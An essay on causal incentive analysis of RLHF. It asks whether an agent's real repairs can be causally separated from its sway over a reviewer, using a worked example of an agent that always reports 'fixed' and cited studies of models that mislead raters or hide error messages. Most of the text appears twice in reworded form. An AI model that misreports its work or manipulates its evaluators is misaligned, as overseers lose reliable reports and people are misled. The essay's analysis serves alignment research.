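# When an AI's effect on the world and its effect on human evaluation cannot be causally separated

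## How a human's rating depends on both the world and what the human is told

Developers train many AI systems on human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a system's outputs, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings. Developers then train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The evaluator is the person whose rating serves as the reward, directly or through a reward model.

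A system can raise its rating by doing better work or by changing what the evaluator thinks of the work, either by informing the evaluator or by deceiving them. Both affect the rating through the evaluator's judgment. Designers want to reward good work and honest information without rewarding manipulation. Whether they can do so depends partly on a question about causal models, which are formal descriptions of what affects what. The structure of such a model may be enough to distinguish acceptable influence from unacceptable influence, or someone may first have to decide, on other grounds, which influence on a person is legitimate and write that decision into the model.

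There is some evidence that training an AI can raise its human ratings with little improvement in its work. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, with 7 billion parameters, on programming problems. They rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for a human rating. Students with programming experience then had ten minutes to judge each program. The share of programs they approved was 14.3 percentage points higher after the training than before it, while the share of correct programs barely changed. These students could run the code and write their own tests, and many evaluators have fewer ways to check.

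In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from a user who sees only the log. The user infers what happened from the log and rates the assistant accordingly. If the user assumes that a clean log probably means success, a hidden failure gets a higher rating than a visible one, and training favours hiding errors. For simplicity, Lang and colleagues assume that what the human observes depends only on the state of the world and never directly on the agent's action. That assumption does not hold for an agent that writes a report on its own work.

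### A repair that the reviewer cannot test

Suppose an agent repairs a program and reports to a reviewer who cannot test it. Careless work fixes the program with probability 0.5, and careful work with probability 0.9. A report of "fixed" earns a rating of 0.9, and an unfavourable report earns 0.1. The agent chooses how carefully to work and whether to report truthfully or always write "fixed".

| Behaviour | Chance that the program works | Chance of a favourable report | Expected rating |
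|---|---|---|---|
| Careless, truthful | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Careful, truthful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| Careless, always favourable | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Careful, always favourable | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The 0.82 comes from a nine-in-ten chance of a rating of 0.9 and a one-in-ten chance of a rating of 0.1. Working carefully raises the expected rating by 0.32 for an agent that can only tell the truth, but not for an agent that can write "fixed" regardless of the outcome. If care takes any effort, the second agent does best to be careless.

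The reviewer in this example is not especially gullible. If we treat the ratings as degrees of belief, a reviewer who reads "fixed" becomes 90% confident that the program works. That confidence is correct when the report comes from the careful agent that always writes "fixed", but 40 points too high when it comes from the careless agent. The report and the reviewer's reaction to it are the same in both cases.

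### Causal models and influence diagrams

A structural causal model consists of variables, arrows between them, and a function for each variable that determines its value from its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and from chance. All the randomness comes from separate chance variables, so once their values are known, the functions determine everything else. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) takes this definition from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

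The repair example needs five variables:

action → repair → report → belief → rating, with a further arrow action → report.

The action consists of the agent's two choices, how much care to take and which reporting rule to follow. The function for the repair compares a random draw with 0.5 or 0.9, depending on the care taken. The function for the report returns the state of the repair if the agent has chosen to report truthfully, and "fixed" otherwise. The reviewer's belief is 0.9 after a favourable report and 0.1 after an unfavourable one, and the rating equals the belief.

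The state of the program can affect the rating only through the report, so there is no arrow from repair to rating. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) treat this as a general constraint on training from feedback: a training objective cannot depend directly on a variable that the developers do not observe. In one of their examples, which is close to the repair case, an agent labels code as correct or incorrect, and a human engineer checks the labels but misses the subtler failures.

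An intervention, written do(repair = broken), replaces the function for one variable with a fixed value and leaves the other functions unchanged. This differs from observing that the program is broken. If half of all agents are careless, a reviewer who discovers a broken program should conclude that the work was careless with probability 5/6. If a saboteur breaks the program after the work is done, its state is not evidence of how careful the agent was, and the probability stays at 1/2. Interventions also show how the reporting rules differ. Under do(repair = broken), the truthful agent's rating is 0.1, while the agent that always writes "fixed" still gets 0.9.

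A causal influence diagram is a causal graph whose nodes represent an agent's decisions, its utility (what it is trying to maximise), and chance events. In the repair example, the action is the decision and the rating is the utility. No function determines the decision until the agent adopts a policy, which is a rule for choosing.

The diagram contains only the arrows, and often that is all anyone has. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that in practice a learning agent has no access to the full structural model and must work from the assumptions in the diagram. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) points out that the missing arrows express those assumptions. An arrow from action to report allows for a direct influence that may turn out to be weak or absent, while leaving the arrow out assumes that no direct influence exists.

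### The instrumental control incentive

One can use a causal diagram to ask which variables an agent has reason to influence. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) gave an early answer in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, counting every variable the agent would benefit from controlling. By that definition, the agent has an incentive to change the reviewer's temperament because a more lenient reviewer would be useful, even if none of its actions can affect that temperament. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticises the definition for including events that the agent cannot bring about.

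The replacement, in the 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues, is the instrumental control incentive. Take a variable X and some alternative decision d, and let X_d be the value that X would have had if the agent had chosen d. Now feed X_d forward to the utility U while the agent's actual decision stays in place everywhere else. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, this substitution changes the expected utility:

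E[U(X_d) | what the agent observes] ≠ E[U | what the agent observes].

The formula tests whether it would matter to the agent if it could choose its decision's effect on X separately from all the decision's other effects. The difference between the formula's two sides is a simple case of a path-specific effect, which is the part of an action's effect that passes along chosen arrows. Side effects do not count, so if every optimal policy fills up a log file that doesn't affect the rating, the agent still has no incentive on the log file.

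Under the graphical criterion, a diagram permits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path, a route that follows the arrows forward, leads from the decision through X to the utility. The path is necessary because, without it, either the decision cannot change X or X cannot change the utility, so the two expectations are equal. To prove that the path is sufficient, Everitt and colleagues show how to construct, for any diagram that contains one, functions under which the incentive appears.

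The reviewer's belief lies on the path from action to rating, so the diagram permits an incentive on it. For an agent with all four options, the best expected rating is 0.90. Replacing the reviewer's belief with the one that careless, truthful work would have produced lowers this to 0.50. For an agent that can only report truthfully, the best option is careful work, with an expected rating of 0.82, and the same substitution lowers it to 0.50. Both agents therefore have an instrumental control incentive on the reviewer's belief. The honest agent has one because good work can earn a good rating only if the reviewer comes to believe that the work is good.

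Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, find the same pattern in human feedback generally. A rater has to observe the behaviour before evaluating it, so a directed path runs from the behaviour through the rater's preferences to the feedback. They also consider giving the rater a second AI system that points out errors and warns of manipulation. This may make manipulation harder, but the path remains, and the agent gains an additional incentive to deceive the second system.

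So an incentive on the evaluator's belief is not a sign of dishonesty, which the criterion was not designed to detect. The criterion is most useful for ruling incentives out, because where no directed path exists, no choice of functions can produce the incentive. Where a path does exist, the incentive may still be absent, as in the repair example. The program's state lies on a directed path from action to rating, so the diagram permits an incentive to repair the program. But for the agent that can always write "fixed", the program's state makes no difference to the rating, which would still be 0.90 with the worse repair that careless work would have produced. The arrows alone do not show that the incentive the designers most wanted is missing.

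Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in their 2019 paper that graphs can overestimate incentives. They also cite Christopher Meek's theorem that two variables are dependent under almost all probability distributions if the graph allows it, and suggest that a similar result probably holds for incentives, which would make such overestimates rare. In the repair example, a small change is enough to restore the missing incentive. Suppose that one time in a hundred a broken program gives itself away and spoils the favourable report. Careful work then earns 0.8992 and careless work 0.8960, so the agent has an incentive on the repair again. The difference is only 0.0032, a hundredth of what the truthful agent gains from care. A diagram does not distinguish an incentive of that size from one strong enough to govern behaviour, and the 2021 paper lists the relative strength of incentives among the things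 its results cannot settle.

Ruling out an incentive with a causal diagram is also reliable only if the diagram leaves out no real effects. A designer who draws no arrow from the action to the reviewer's mood can conclude that the agent has no incentive to flatter, but this is false if flattery works. The 2019 paper gives the example of a Super Mario game in which the right sequence of moves can make the game run arbitrary code. No reasonable person would have drawn an arrow for that effect beforehand.

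### Informing, persuading and manipulating

As working definitions, to inform an evaluator is to supply evidence that would have been different if the facts had been different, and to persuade one is to try to move their judgment in a chosen direction by argument, emphasis or tone. A persuader may be right and may act fairly. Manipulation is harder to define. *Introduction to Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* notes that people usually take manipulation and deception to be intentional. Ward and colleagues mention "intentional and covert influence" as one definition, though a reader of their post objected that almost anything plays on somebody's biases.

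These definitions are provisional, and the last row of the table is already a hard case for them. The careful agent that always writes "fixed" does not inform the reviewer in the sense just given, because it would have written the same word even if the program were still broken. Yet the reviewer ends up with exactly the right amount of confidence. One could call the message harmless, or a lie that happens to have good results on average, and it isn't obvious that more causal detail would show which description is right.

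### Four levels of description

How much we can say about such cases depends on how detailed the description is. The simplest description contains only the arrows. All four behaviours in the table have the same arrows, so truthful and untruthful reporting look the same at this level.

Adding the functions to the causal graph separates them. Once the agent's policy is specified, one can set the repair to "broken" and check whether the report changes. One can also compute the ratings, the size of each incentive, and how far the reviewer's confidence departs from the real success rate. Whether causal structure can identify manipulation can therefore depend on whether "causal structure" means the arrows alone or the arrows with their functions.

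A description can also include the agent's aims and beliefs. Friedl and colleagues do this with two models, one of the environment as it is and one of the environment as the agent represents it. An answer is truthful if it matches the first model and honest if it gives the most probable value according to the second. For example, two agents might both work carefully and write "fixed" without checking the result. One correctly expects careful repairs to succeed nine times in ten, while the other wrongly expects them to succeed only twice in ten. Only the first agent is honest, even though their reports are true equally often and earn the same ratings, and the same functions govern the repair, the report and the reviewer.

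Aims can make a similar difference. Everitt and colleagues (2019) discuss admissions at Berkeley, where men had a higher admission rate than women because women applied to more competitive departments. They imagine two universities that both consider which department an applicant chose. One does so to fill each department to the right size, the other because the choice is a proxy for gender and it wants to skew the student body. The pathway from gender to admission is the same in both, but their aims differ, and an outsider may not be able to find out what those aims are. Everitt and colleagues suggest that aims are easier to know with a machine learning system, since the people who train it know what objective it optimises.

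I would be more comfortable with that if the training objective settled what the trained agent pursues.

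## How a human's rating depends on both the world and what the human is told

Developers train many AI systems on human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a system's outputs, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings. Developers then train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The evaluator is the person whose rating serves as the reward, either directly or through a reward model.

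A system can raise its rating by doing better work or by changing what the evaluator thinks of the work, whether by informing the evaluator or by tricking them. Both routes affect the rating through the evaluator's judgment. Designers want to reward good work and honest information without rewarding manipulation. Whether they can do so depends partly on whether the structure of a causal model, which is a formal description of what affects what, is enough to tell acceptable influence from unacceptable. If it isn't, somebody may have to decide first, on other grounds, which influence on a person is legitimate, and write that decision into the model.

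There is some evidence that training can raise human ratings with little change in the correctness of the work. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model that was small for its time, with 7 billion parameters, on programming problems. As a stand-in for a human rating, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. Students with programming experience then had ten minutes to judge each program. The share they approved was 14.3 percentage points higher after the training than before it, while the share of correct programs barely changed. The students could run the code and write their own tests, and many evaluators have fewer ways to check.

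*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes how a human's rating can diverge from what actually happened. In one example, an assistant installs software for a user who sees only the log, and the assistant can hide error messages. The user rates the assistant based on what the log leads them to believe. If the user assumes that a log without errors means the installation probably succeeded, a hidden failure gets a higher rating than a visible one, and training favours hiding errors. For simplicity, the paper assumes that what the human observes depends only on the state of the world and never directly on the agent's action. An agent that writes a report on its own work breaks that assumption.

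### A repair that the reviewer cannot test

Suppose an agent repairs a program and reports to a reviewer who cannot test it. Careless work fixes the program with probability 0.5, and careful work with probability 0.9. The reviewer gives a rating of 0.9 after a favourable report ("fixed") and 0.1 after an unfavourable one. The agent chooses how carefully to work and whether to report truthfully or write "fixed" regardless of the outcome.

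| Behaviour | Chance that the program works | Chance of a favourable report | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless, truthful | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Careful, truthful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| Careless, always favourable | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Careful, always favourable | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The 0.82 is the expected rating given a 90% chance of a 0.9 and a 10% chance of a 0.1. An agent that can only tell the truth gains 0.32 by working carefully, but one that can write "fixed" whatever the outcome gains nothing from care. If care takes any effort, the second agent does best to be careless.

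The reviewer in this example is not especially gullible. If we treat ratings as degrees of belief, a reviewer who hears "fixed" becomes 90% confident that the program works. That confidence is exactly right when the report comes from the careful agent, which always writes "fixed", but 40 points too high when it comes from the careless agent. The report and the reviewer's reaction to it are the same in both cases.

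### Causal models and influence diagrams

A structural causal model consists of variables, arrows between them, and a function for each variable that determines its value from its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and from separate chance variables. The chance variables contain all the randomness, so once their values are set, the functions determine everything else. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) takes this definition from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

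The repair example needs five variables:

action → repair → report → belief → rating, with a further arrow action → report.

The agent's action consists of two choices, how much care to take and which reporting rule to follow. The repair function compares a random draw with 0.5 or 0.9, depending on the care taken. The report function returns the actual state of the repair if the agent has chosen to be truthful, and "fixed" otherwise. The reviewer's rating equals their belief, which is 0.9 after a favourable report and 0.1 after an unfavourable one.

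There is no arrow from repair to rating, so the state of the program can affect the rating only through the report. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a general constraint on training from feedback: a training objective cannot depend directly on a variable that the developers do not observe. In one of the paper's examples, which is close to the repair case, an agent labels code as correct or incorrect, and a human engineer checks the labels but misses the subtler failures.

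An intervention, written do(repair = broken), replaces the function for one variable with a fixed value and leaves the other functions alone. This is different from finding the program broken. If half of all agents are careless, a reviewer who discovers a broken program should conclude that the work was careless with probability 5/6. If a saboteur breaks every program after the agent has finished, the reviewer can't infer anything about the agent's care from a broken program, and the probability stays at 1/2. The rating under do(repair = broken) also depends on the reporting rule. The truthful agent gets 0.1, while the agent that always writes "fixed" still gets 0.9.

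A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with nodes for an agent's decisions, its utility (what it is trying to maximise), and chance events. In the repair example, the action is the decision and the rating is the utility. No function determines the decision until the agent adopts a policy, which is a rule for choosing.

The diagram contains only the arrows. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a learning agent in practice has no access to the full structural model and has to work from the diagram's assumptions. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) points out that those assumptions lie in the missing arrows. Including an arrow from action to report allows for an influence that may turn out to be weak or absent, while omitting it assumes that the action has no direct influence on the report.

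### The instrumental control incentive

A causal diagram can help identify which variables an agent has reason to influence. An early paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), counted every variable the agent would benefit from controlling. By that definition, the agent has an incentive to change the reviewer's temperament even if it has no way to do so, because a more lenient reviewer would be useful. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticises the definition for including events that the agent cannot bring about.

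The replacement, in the 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues, is the instrumental control incentive. Take a variable X and some alternative decision d, and let X_d be the value that X would have had if the agent had chosen d. Now feed X_d forward to the utility U while the agent's actual decision stays in place everywhere else. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, this substitution changes the expected utility:

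E[U(X_d) | what the agent observes] ≠ E[U | what the agent observes].

The formula tests whether it would matter to the agent if it could choose its decision's effect on X separately from all its other effects. Side effects do not count, so if every optimal policy also fills up a log file that has no bearing on the rating, the agent has no incentive to control the log file. The difference between the formula's two sides is a simple case of a path-specific effect, the part of an action's effect that travels along chosen arrows.

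The graphical criterion is that a diagram permits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path, a route that follows the arrows forward, leads from the decision through X to the utility. If no path leads from the decision to X, changing the decision doesn't change X, and if no path leads from X to the utility, changing X doesn't change the utility. In either case the two expectations are equal, so there is no incentive. To prove the converse, Everitt and colleagues show how to construct, for any diagram that contains such a path, functions under which the incentive appears.

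The reviewer's belief lies on the path from action to rating, so the diagram permits an instrumental control incentive on it. An agent with all four options can get an expected rating of at most 0.90, but this falls to 0.50 if the reviewer's belief is replaced with the one that careless, truthful work would have produced. An agent that can only report truthfully does best with careful work, which has an expected rating of 0.82, and the same replacement lowers this to 0.50 too. Both agents therefore have the incentive. The truthful agent has it because good work can get a good rating only if the reviewer comes to believe that the work is good.

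In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Ward, Everitt and colleagues find the same pattern in human feedback generally. A rater must observe the behaviour before evaluating it, so the rater's preferences lie on a directed path from behaviour to feedback. They also consider giving the rater a helper, a second AI system that points out errors and warns of manipulation. The helper may make manipulation harder, but the path remains, and the agent also gains an incentive to deceive the helper.

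So an incentive on the evaluator's belief is not a sign of dishonesty. The criterion is good at ruling incentives out, because where no directed path exists, no choice of functions can produce the incentive. Where a path does exist, the incentive may still be absent, as in the repair example. The program's state lies on a directed path from action to rating, so the diagram permits an incentive to repair the program. But for the agent that can always write "fixed", the program's state makes no difference to the rating. If we substitute the worse repair that careless work would have produced, the rating is still 0.90. The agent therefore lacks the incentive that the designers most wanted, and the diagram alone cannot show this.

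Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in their 2019 paper that graphs can overestimate incentives. They also cite a theorem by Christopher Meek, which says that almost all probability distributions make two variables dependent where the graph allows it, and suggest that a similar result probably holds for incentives. In the repair example, a small change is enough to restore the missing incentive. Suppose that one time in a hundred a broken program visibly fails and spoils the favourable report. Careful work then earns 0.8992 and careless work 0.8960, so there is again an incentive on the repair. The difference of 0.0032 is a hundredth of what the truthful agent gains from care. The diagram does not distinguish an incentive of that size from one that would govern behaviour, and the 2021 paper lists the relative strength of incentives among the things its results cannot settle.

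Ruling out an incentive also has a weakness, because the conclusion can be wrong if the diagram is missing an arrow. A designer who draws no arrow from the action to the reviewer's mood can conclude that the agent has no incentive to flatter, but this is false if flattery works. The 2019 paper gives the example of a Super Mario game in which the right sequence of moves can make the game run arbitrary code, an arrow that few designers would have thought to draw beforehand.

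### Informing, persuading and manipulating

The everyday words for influencing a judgment need working definitions. To inform an evaluator is to supply evidence that would have been different if the facts had been different. To persuade is to try to move a judgment in a chosen direction by argument, emphasis or tone, and a persuader may be right and act fairly. Manipulation is harder to define. *Introduction to Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* observes that people usually take manipulation and deception to be intentional. Ward and colleagues mention "intentional and covert influence" as one definition, though a reader of their post objected that almost anything plays on somebody's biases.

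These meanings are provisional, and the last row of the table fits them poorly. The careful agent that always writes "fixed" does not inform the reviewer in the sense just given, because it would have written the same word if the program were still broken. Yet it leaves the reviewer with the right degree of confidence. One could call this harmless, or a lie that happens to have good results on average, and it isn't obvious that more causal detail would settle which it is.

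### Four levels of description

How much we can say about such cases depends on how detailed the description is. The simplest description contains only the arrows. All four behaviours in the table have the same arrows, so truthful and untruthful reporting look the same in this description.

Adding the functions separates them. Once the agent's policy is specified, one can set the repair to "broken" and check whether the report changes. One can also compute the ratings, the size of each incentive, and how far the reviewer's confidence differs from the real success rate. Whether causal structure can identify manipulation can therefore depend on whether "causal structure" means the arrows alone or the arrows with their functions.

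A description can also include the agent's aims and beliefs. Friedl and colleagues do this with two models, one of the actual environment and one of the environment as the agent represents it. An answer is truthful if it matches the actual environment, and honest if it gives the value that is most probable according to the agent's own model. Two agents might both make repairs carefully and write "fixed" without checking the result. One correctly expects careful repairs to succeed nine times in ten, while the other wrongly expects them to succeed only twice in ten. Their reports are true equally often and receive the same ratings. The functions that govern the repair, the report and the reviewer are also identical, but only the agent that expects success is honest.

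Aims can make a similar difference. Everitt and colleagues (2019) discuss admissions at Berkeley, where men had a higher admission rate than women because women applied to more competitive departments. They imagine two universities that both consider an applicant's chosen department. One does so to fill each department to the right size, while the other uses the choice as a proxy for gender because it wants to skew its student body. The pathway from gender to admission is the same in both, but the universities have different aims, which an outsider may not be able to discover. Everitt and colleagues suggest that this is easier with a machine learning system, since the people who train it know what objective it optimises.

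That reassurance holds only if the training objective determines what the trained agent pursues, and Friedl and colleagues argue that it need not. An agent that learns to label code correctly and one that learns to predict the engineer's labels behave identically until the engineer mislabels a piece of code.

The fullest description adds a value judgment about which influence is legitimate. In the Berkeley case, one approach to fairness requires someone to label the pathway from gender to admission as fair or unfair before the analysis starts. A designer could label the repair example in the same way, by declaring that an agent may win the reviewer's confidence with a test result but not with flattery. Most people would agree with that label, but researchers disagree about whether they need such labels or can rely on the arrows, the functions, or the agent's aims and beliefs instead.

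## Why a rating has no fixed share for the world and share for persuasion

Labelling one pathway fair and another unfair is most useful if the designer can then work out how much of a rating came through each. In the repair example, the designer cannot do this, even knowing all the arrows and functions.

An agent that switches from careless work and truthful reports to careful work and always favourable reports raises its expected rating from 0.50 to 0.90. How this gain of 0.40 divides between the better program and the report depends on which change comes first. If the agent starts working carefully first, the rating rises to 0.82 and the new reporting rule then adds 0.08, so the work accounts for 0.32 of the gain and the report for the rest. If the agent changes its reporting rule first, the rating rises straight to 0.90 and careful work adds nothing, so the report accounts for the whole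 0.40.

Let w be 1 for careful work and 0 for careless work, and let r be 1 for the always favourable report and 0 for the truthful one. A single formula then gives all four ratings:

expected rating = 0.50 + 0.32w + 0.40r − 0.32wr.

The last term is an interaction that appears only when the agent makes both changes, so someone has to decide how to assign it. Subtracting it from the work's share leaves 0 for the work and 0.40 for the report. Subtracting it from the report's share leaves 0.32 for the work and 0.08 for the report, and dividing it equally gives 0.16 and 0.24. Each split adds up to 0.40, and nothing in the model favours one over the others.

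The interaction arises because the work can affect the rating only through the report, not because of the particular numbers. If the report ignores the program's state, the work has no effect on the rating. The split would be fixed if the ratings were additive, for example if a reviewer could see whether the program worked and gave separate points for that and for a well-written report. But an evaluator who needs the report to find out about the work can't score the two separately.

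### Direct and indirect effects

Statisticians know this problem from mediation analysis, which studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first appeared in 2001) defines both kinds of effect in a way that works even when causes interact.

Take the repair as the mediator. Let b be the baseline action (careless and truthful) and a the new action (careful and always favourable). For the natural direct effect, change the action to a but keep the repair as it would have been under b:

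direct effect = E[rating(a, repair under b)] − E[rating(b)] = 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40.

For the natural indirect effect, keep the action at b but give the program the repair it would have had under a:

indirect effect = E[rating(b, repair under a)] − E[rating(b)] = 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32.

These add up to 0.72, but the total effect is only 0.40. Pearl proves that the total always equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse move, from a back to b. The reverse direct effect here is 0.82 − 0.90 = −0.08, so the total is 0.32 − (−0.08) = 0.40. In a linear model, reversing a move only changes the sign of its effect, so the two forward effects add up to the total.

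The parts can also add up to less than the whole. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when receiving a certain drug, which works only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect, because an untreated patient takes no aspirin and the drug does nothing without it. If aspirin alone does nothing either, the indirect effect is also zero, yet the treated patient recovers. Something similar could happen with a reviewer who runs a program only if the agent persuades them to. A working program and persuasion would raise the rating together, but neither would raise it alone.

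Later work assigns the interaction to one effect or the other by convention. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) combines a "pure" effect along some paths with a "total" effect, which includes the interaction, along the rest, so that the two add up to the overall effect. *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) measures the indirect effect with the action already at its new value. By that definition, the indirect effect through the repair is 0.90 − 0.90 = 0, while Pearl's definition gives 0.32, and both are called the "natural indirect effect". The direct effect is ambiguous too. *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models* (2019) notes that with an interaction, the direct effect can depend on the level at which one holds the mediator.

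So "80% of this rating came from the work" (0.32 out of 0.40) can be correct under one convention and "none of it did" under another. People can disagree about these percentages and still agree on all the facts.

### When no experiment can isolate a path

In the repair example, the designer could at least calculate each candidate share. With more variables, the designer may not be able to, because the effect along a chosen path may depend on something no experiment reveals.

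Pearl's general definition of a path-specific effect starts with a choice of arrows. Each variable's function receives the values that the new action produces along the chosen arrows, and the values that its parents would have had under the baseline action along all other arrows. The path-specific effect is the difference that the new action makes to the outcome in this altered model.

Suppose the reviewer can now see a test result and the look of the code, and that both depend on the program's quality:

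care → quality → test result → rating, with a further path quality → look → rating.

The designer wants to count influence through the test result but not through the look. Finding the permitted part requires the rating the reviewer would give if the test result came from careful work and the look came from careless work. But both depend on the program's quality, and a program can't have the quality that careful work would produce and the quality that careless work would produce at the same time.

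Suppose that working programs pass the test and look polished, while broken ones fail and look rough. The reviewer rates a program 0.9 if it passes or looks polished, and 0.1 otherwise. Careless work then receives an average rating of 0.50 and careful work 0.82, as with the truthful agent earlier. The effect through the test result alone depends on how careless and careful work would each have turned out on the same program.

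| How the outcomes relate on the same program | Programs that at least one kind of work would fix | Effect through the test result alone |
|---|---|---|
| Careful work fixes everything that careless work would have fixed | 90% | 0.32 |
| The two outcomes are independent | 95% | 0.36 |
| Careless work would have fixed everything that careful work leaves broken | 100% | 0.40 |

In all three rows, careless work fixes 50% of programs and careful work fixes 90%, so an experiment that assigns care at random gives the same results in each. Showing the reviewer a mismatch, such as a passing test beside untidy code, would reveal how the reviewer reacts to it, but not how often mismatches would arise. That frequency depends on how the same program would turn out under careless work and under careful work, and nobody observes both outcomes.

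Avin, Shpitser and Pearl found the general pattern in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (2005). They call a variable a recanting witness if the action affects it along an allowed path and if both an allowed path and a forbidden path lead from it to the outcome. The program's quality is such a variable. It has to take one value along the path to the test result and another along the path to the look, like a witness who changes their story.

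If a diagram contains a recanting witness, no set of experiments on its variables can determine the path-specific effect in general. If it contains none, experiments are enough, provided the model is Markovian, meaning that no hidden cause affects more than one variable. Avin and colleagues also show that every effect that passes their test is equivalent to one in which the only blocked arrows are those leaving the action. The original repair example meets this condition, because separating the report's direct effect from the repair's requires blocking only action → report. Its split therefore has no recanting witness, although the interaction is still a problem for it.

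Their proof centers on two small models that give the same results in every experiment. In both, an action lowers the chance that a variable equals 1 from two thirds to one third. When the action changes, the variable changes for every individual in one model but for only one in three in the other. Any effect that depends on how many individuals change therefore differs between the models, so experiments alone cannot determine it.

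Their medical example shows that whether an effect can be isolated depends on the structure of the causal diagram. In a simplified model, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which calls for antibiotics, and headaches, which call for painkillers. Pneumonia also affects survival directly, but headaches affect it only through the painkillers. A researcher can isolate AZT's effect on survival with the painkillers' influence switched off, but not with the antibiotics' influence switched off, because pneumonia is then a recanting witness.

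The AI safety paper *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), which proposes training agents on path-specific effects, states this theorem backwards. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt write that an effect is not identifiable if and only if there is no such variable. In the original theorem, an effect is identifiable if and only if there is no such variable, and *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) also lists the absence of such a variable as a requirement for identification. The mistake seems to be only in the wording, since Farquhar and colleagues later give a variable of this kind as the reason their own effects are not identifiable.

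Each way around the problem needs an extra assumption. Avin and colleagues mention linear models as an exception. Suppose the reviewer starts from 0.1 and adds 0.4 for a passed test and 0.4 for a polished look. Careless and careful work still earn 0.50 and 0.82, but the effect through the test result is 0.16 in every row of the table, because the reviewer's response to the test no longer depends on the look.

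Another way to get a single answer is to know the functions. In the original example, both kinds of work face the same random draw, so careful work fixes everything that careless work would have fixed, and the answer is 0.32. Farquhar and colleagues similarly note that designers of simulated environments can assume the independence between counterfactuals that experiments can't establish. The difficulty returns when the simulation has to stand in for a real evaluator, because the function written for a simulated reviewer may not match that of the person who will do the rating. Without either assumption, it may still be possible to bound the effect, here between 0.32 and 0.40.

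### Dividing the action into parts

Natural effects face a further objection, even without a recanting witness. Pearl acknowledges that measuring one directly would require testing the same patients both with and without the treatment. His formulas avoid this by assuming that certain outcomes under one action are independent of outcomes under another. No experiment can check such an assumption, since nobody sees the same patient under both actions. *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* calls the identification of natural effects somewhat controversial because such assumptions may be too restrictive for many applications in the health sciences.

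James Robins and Thomas Richardson avoid the impossible comparison by asking whether the action has components that someone could set separately, rather than imagining one action that takes different values along different paths. Their example is smoking. Suppose nicotine harms the heart only by raising blood pressure, while the other substances in cigarettes harm it in other ways. A trial with nicotine-free cigarettes would then show what those other substances do by themselves. Effects defined this way are called separable effects.

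This approach suits the repair example because an experimenter could assign the level of care and the reporting rule separately, giving a trial with four groups, one for each row of the original table. The rating of 0.82 is then the average in the group with careful work and truthful reports, so nobody has to ask what would have happened to a particular program under the other action.

Splitting the action into components works only if the components together reproduce the original action and each affects the rating only along its own paths. An agent that works carefully might also write more confident reports. Setting its level of care would then also change how it persuades, so the experimenter would have to control the wording of the reports too.

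Splitting the action doesn't remove the recanting witness when the paths divide at a later variable. In the earlier example, care affects both the test result and the look of the code through the program's quality. Describing quality in more detail can help. If debugging changes only whether the program is correct, formatting changes only how tidy it looks, and the test result depends only on correctness, then an experimenter can vary debugging and formatting separately. The recanting witness disappears because "quality" was really two variables. Redrawing the diagram this way is justified only if programs and reviewers actually work like this.

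A rating may sometimes have no separate components for the agent's effect on the world and its persuasion of the user. Suppose the agent writes an explanation that teaches the user how the program works. Because the user understands the program, they can run it correctly and recover from errors, which improves their situation. The same understanding makes them more confident in the agent and more inclined to rate it highly. Both effects pass through the user's understanding, so that understanding is a recanting witness if the designer wants to count only the successful runs.

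An experimenter could replace the explanation with a script that runs the program automatically, to see how users rate the agent when they get a successful run without an explanation. But users would also lose the ability to cope with errors the script didn't anticipate, so the trial would measure the effect of the script, not how much of the explanation's effect came from its practical help. The experimenter could instead have one person read the explanation and run the program, and another person rate only the result. This is a sensible way to evaluate software, but it reveals little about why someone who read the explanation would give the rating they did.

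### What the agent can learn from its rewards

An agent that has to learn its goal from its rewards faces a problem related to the designer's problem of interpreting a rating. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealised agent that learns about its goal from observations. It argues that such an agent can never distinguish a message, such as a reward, from what the message refers to. If people send a large reward because something about the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that they were pleased by sending the reward, and "no observation can refute that".

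Applied to the repair example, the argument compares two hypotheses:

- **World:** the reward depends on whether the program works.
- **Signal:** the reward depends on the rating that arrives.

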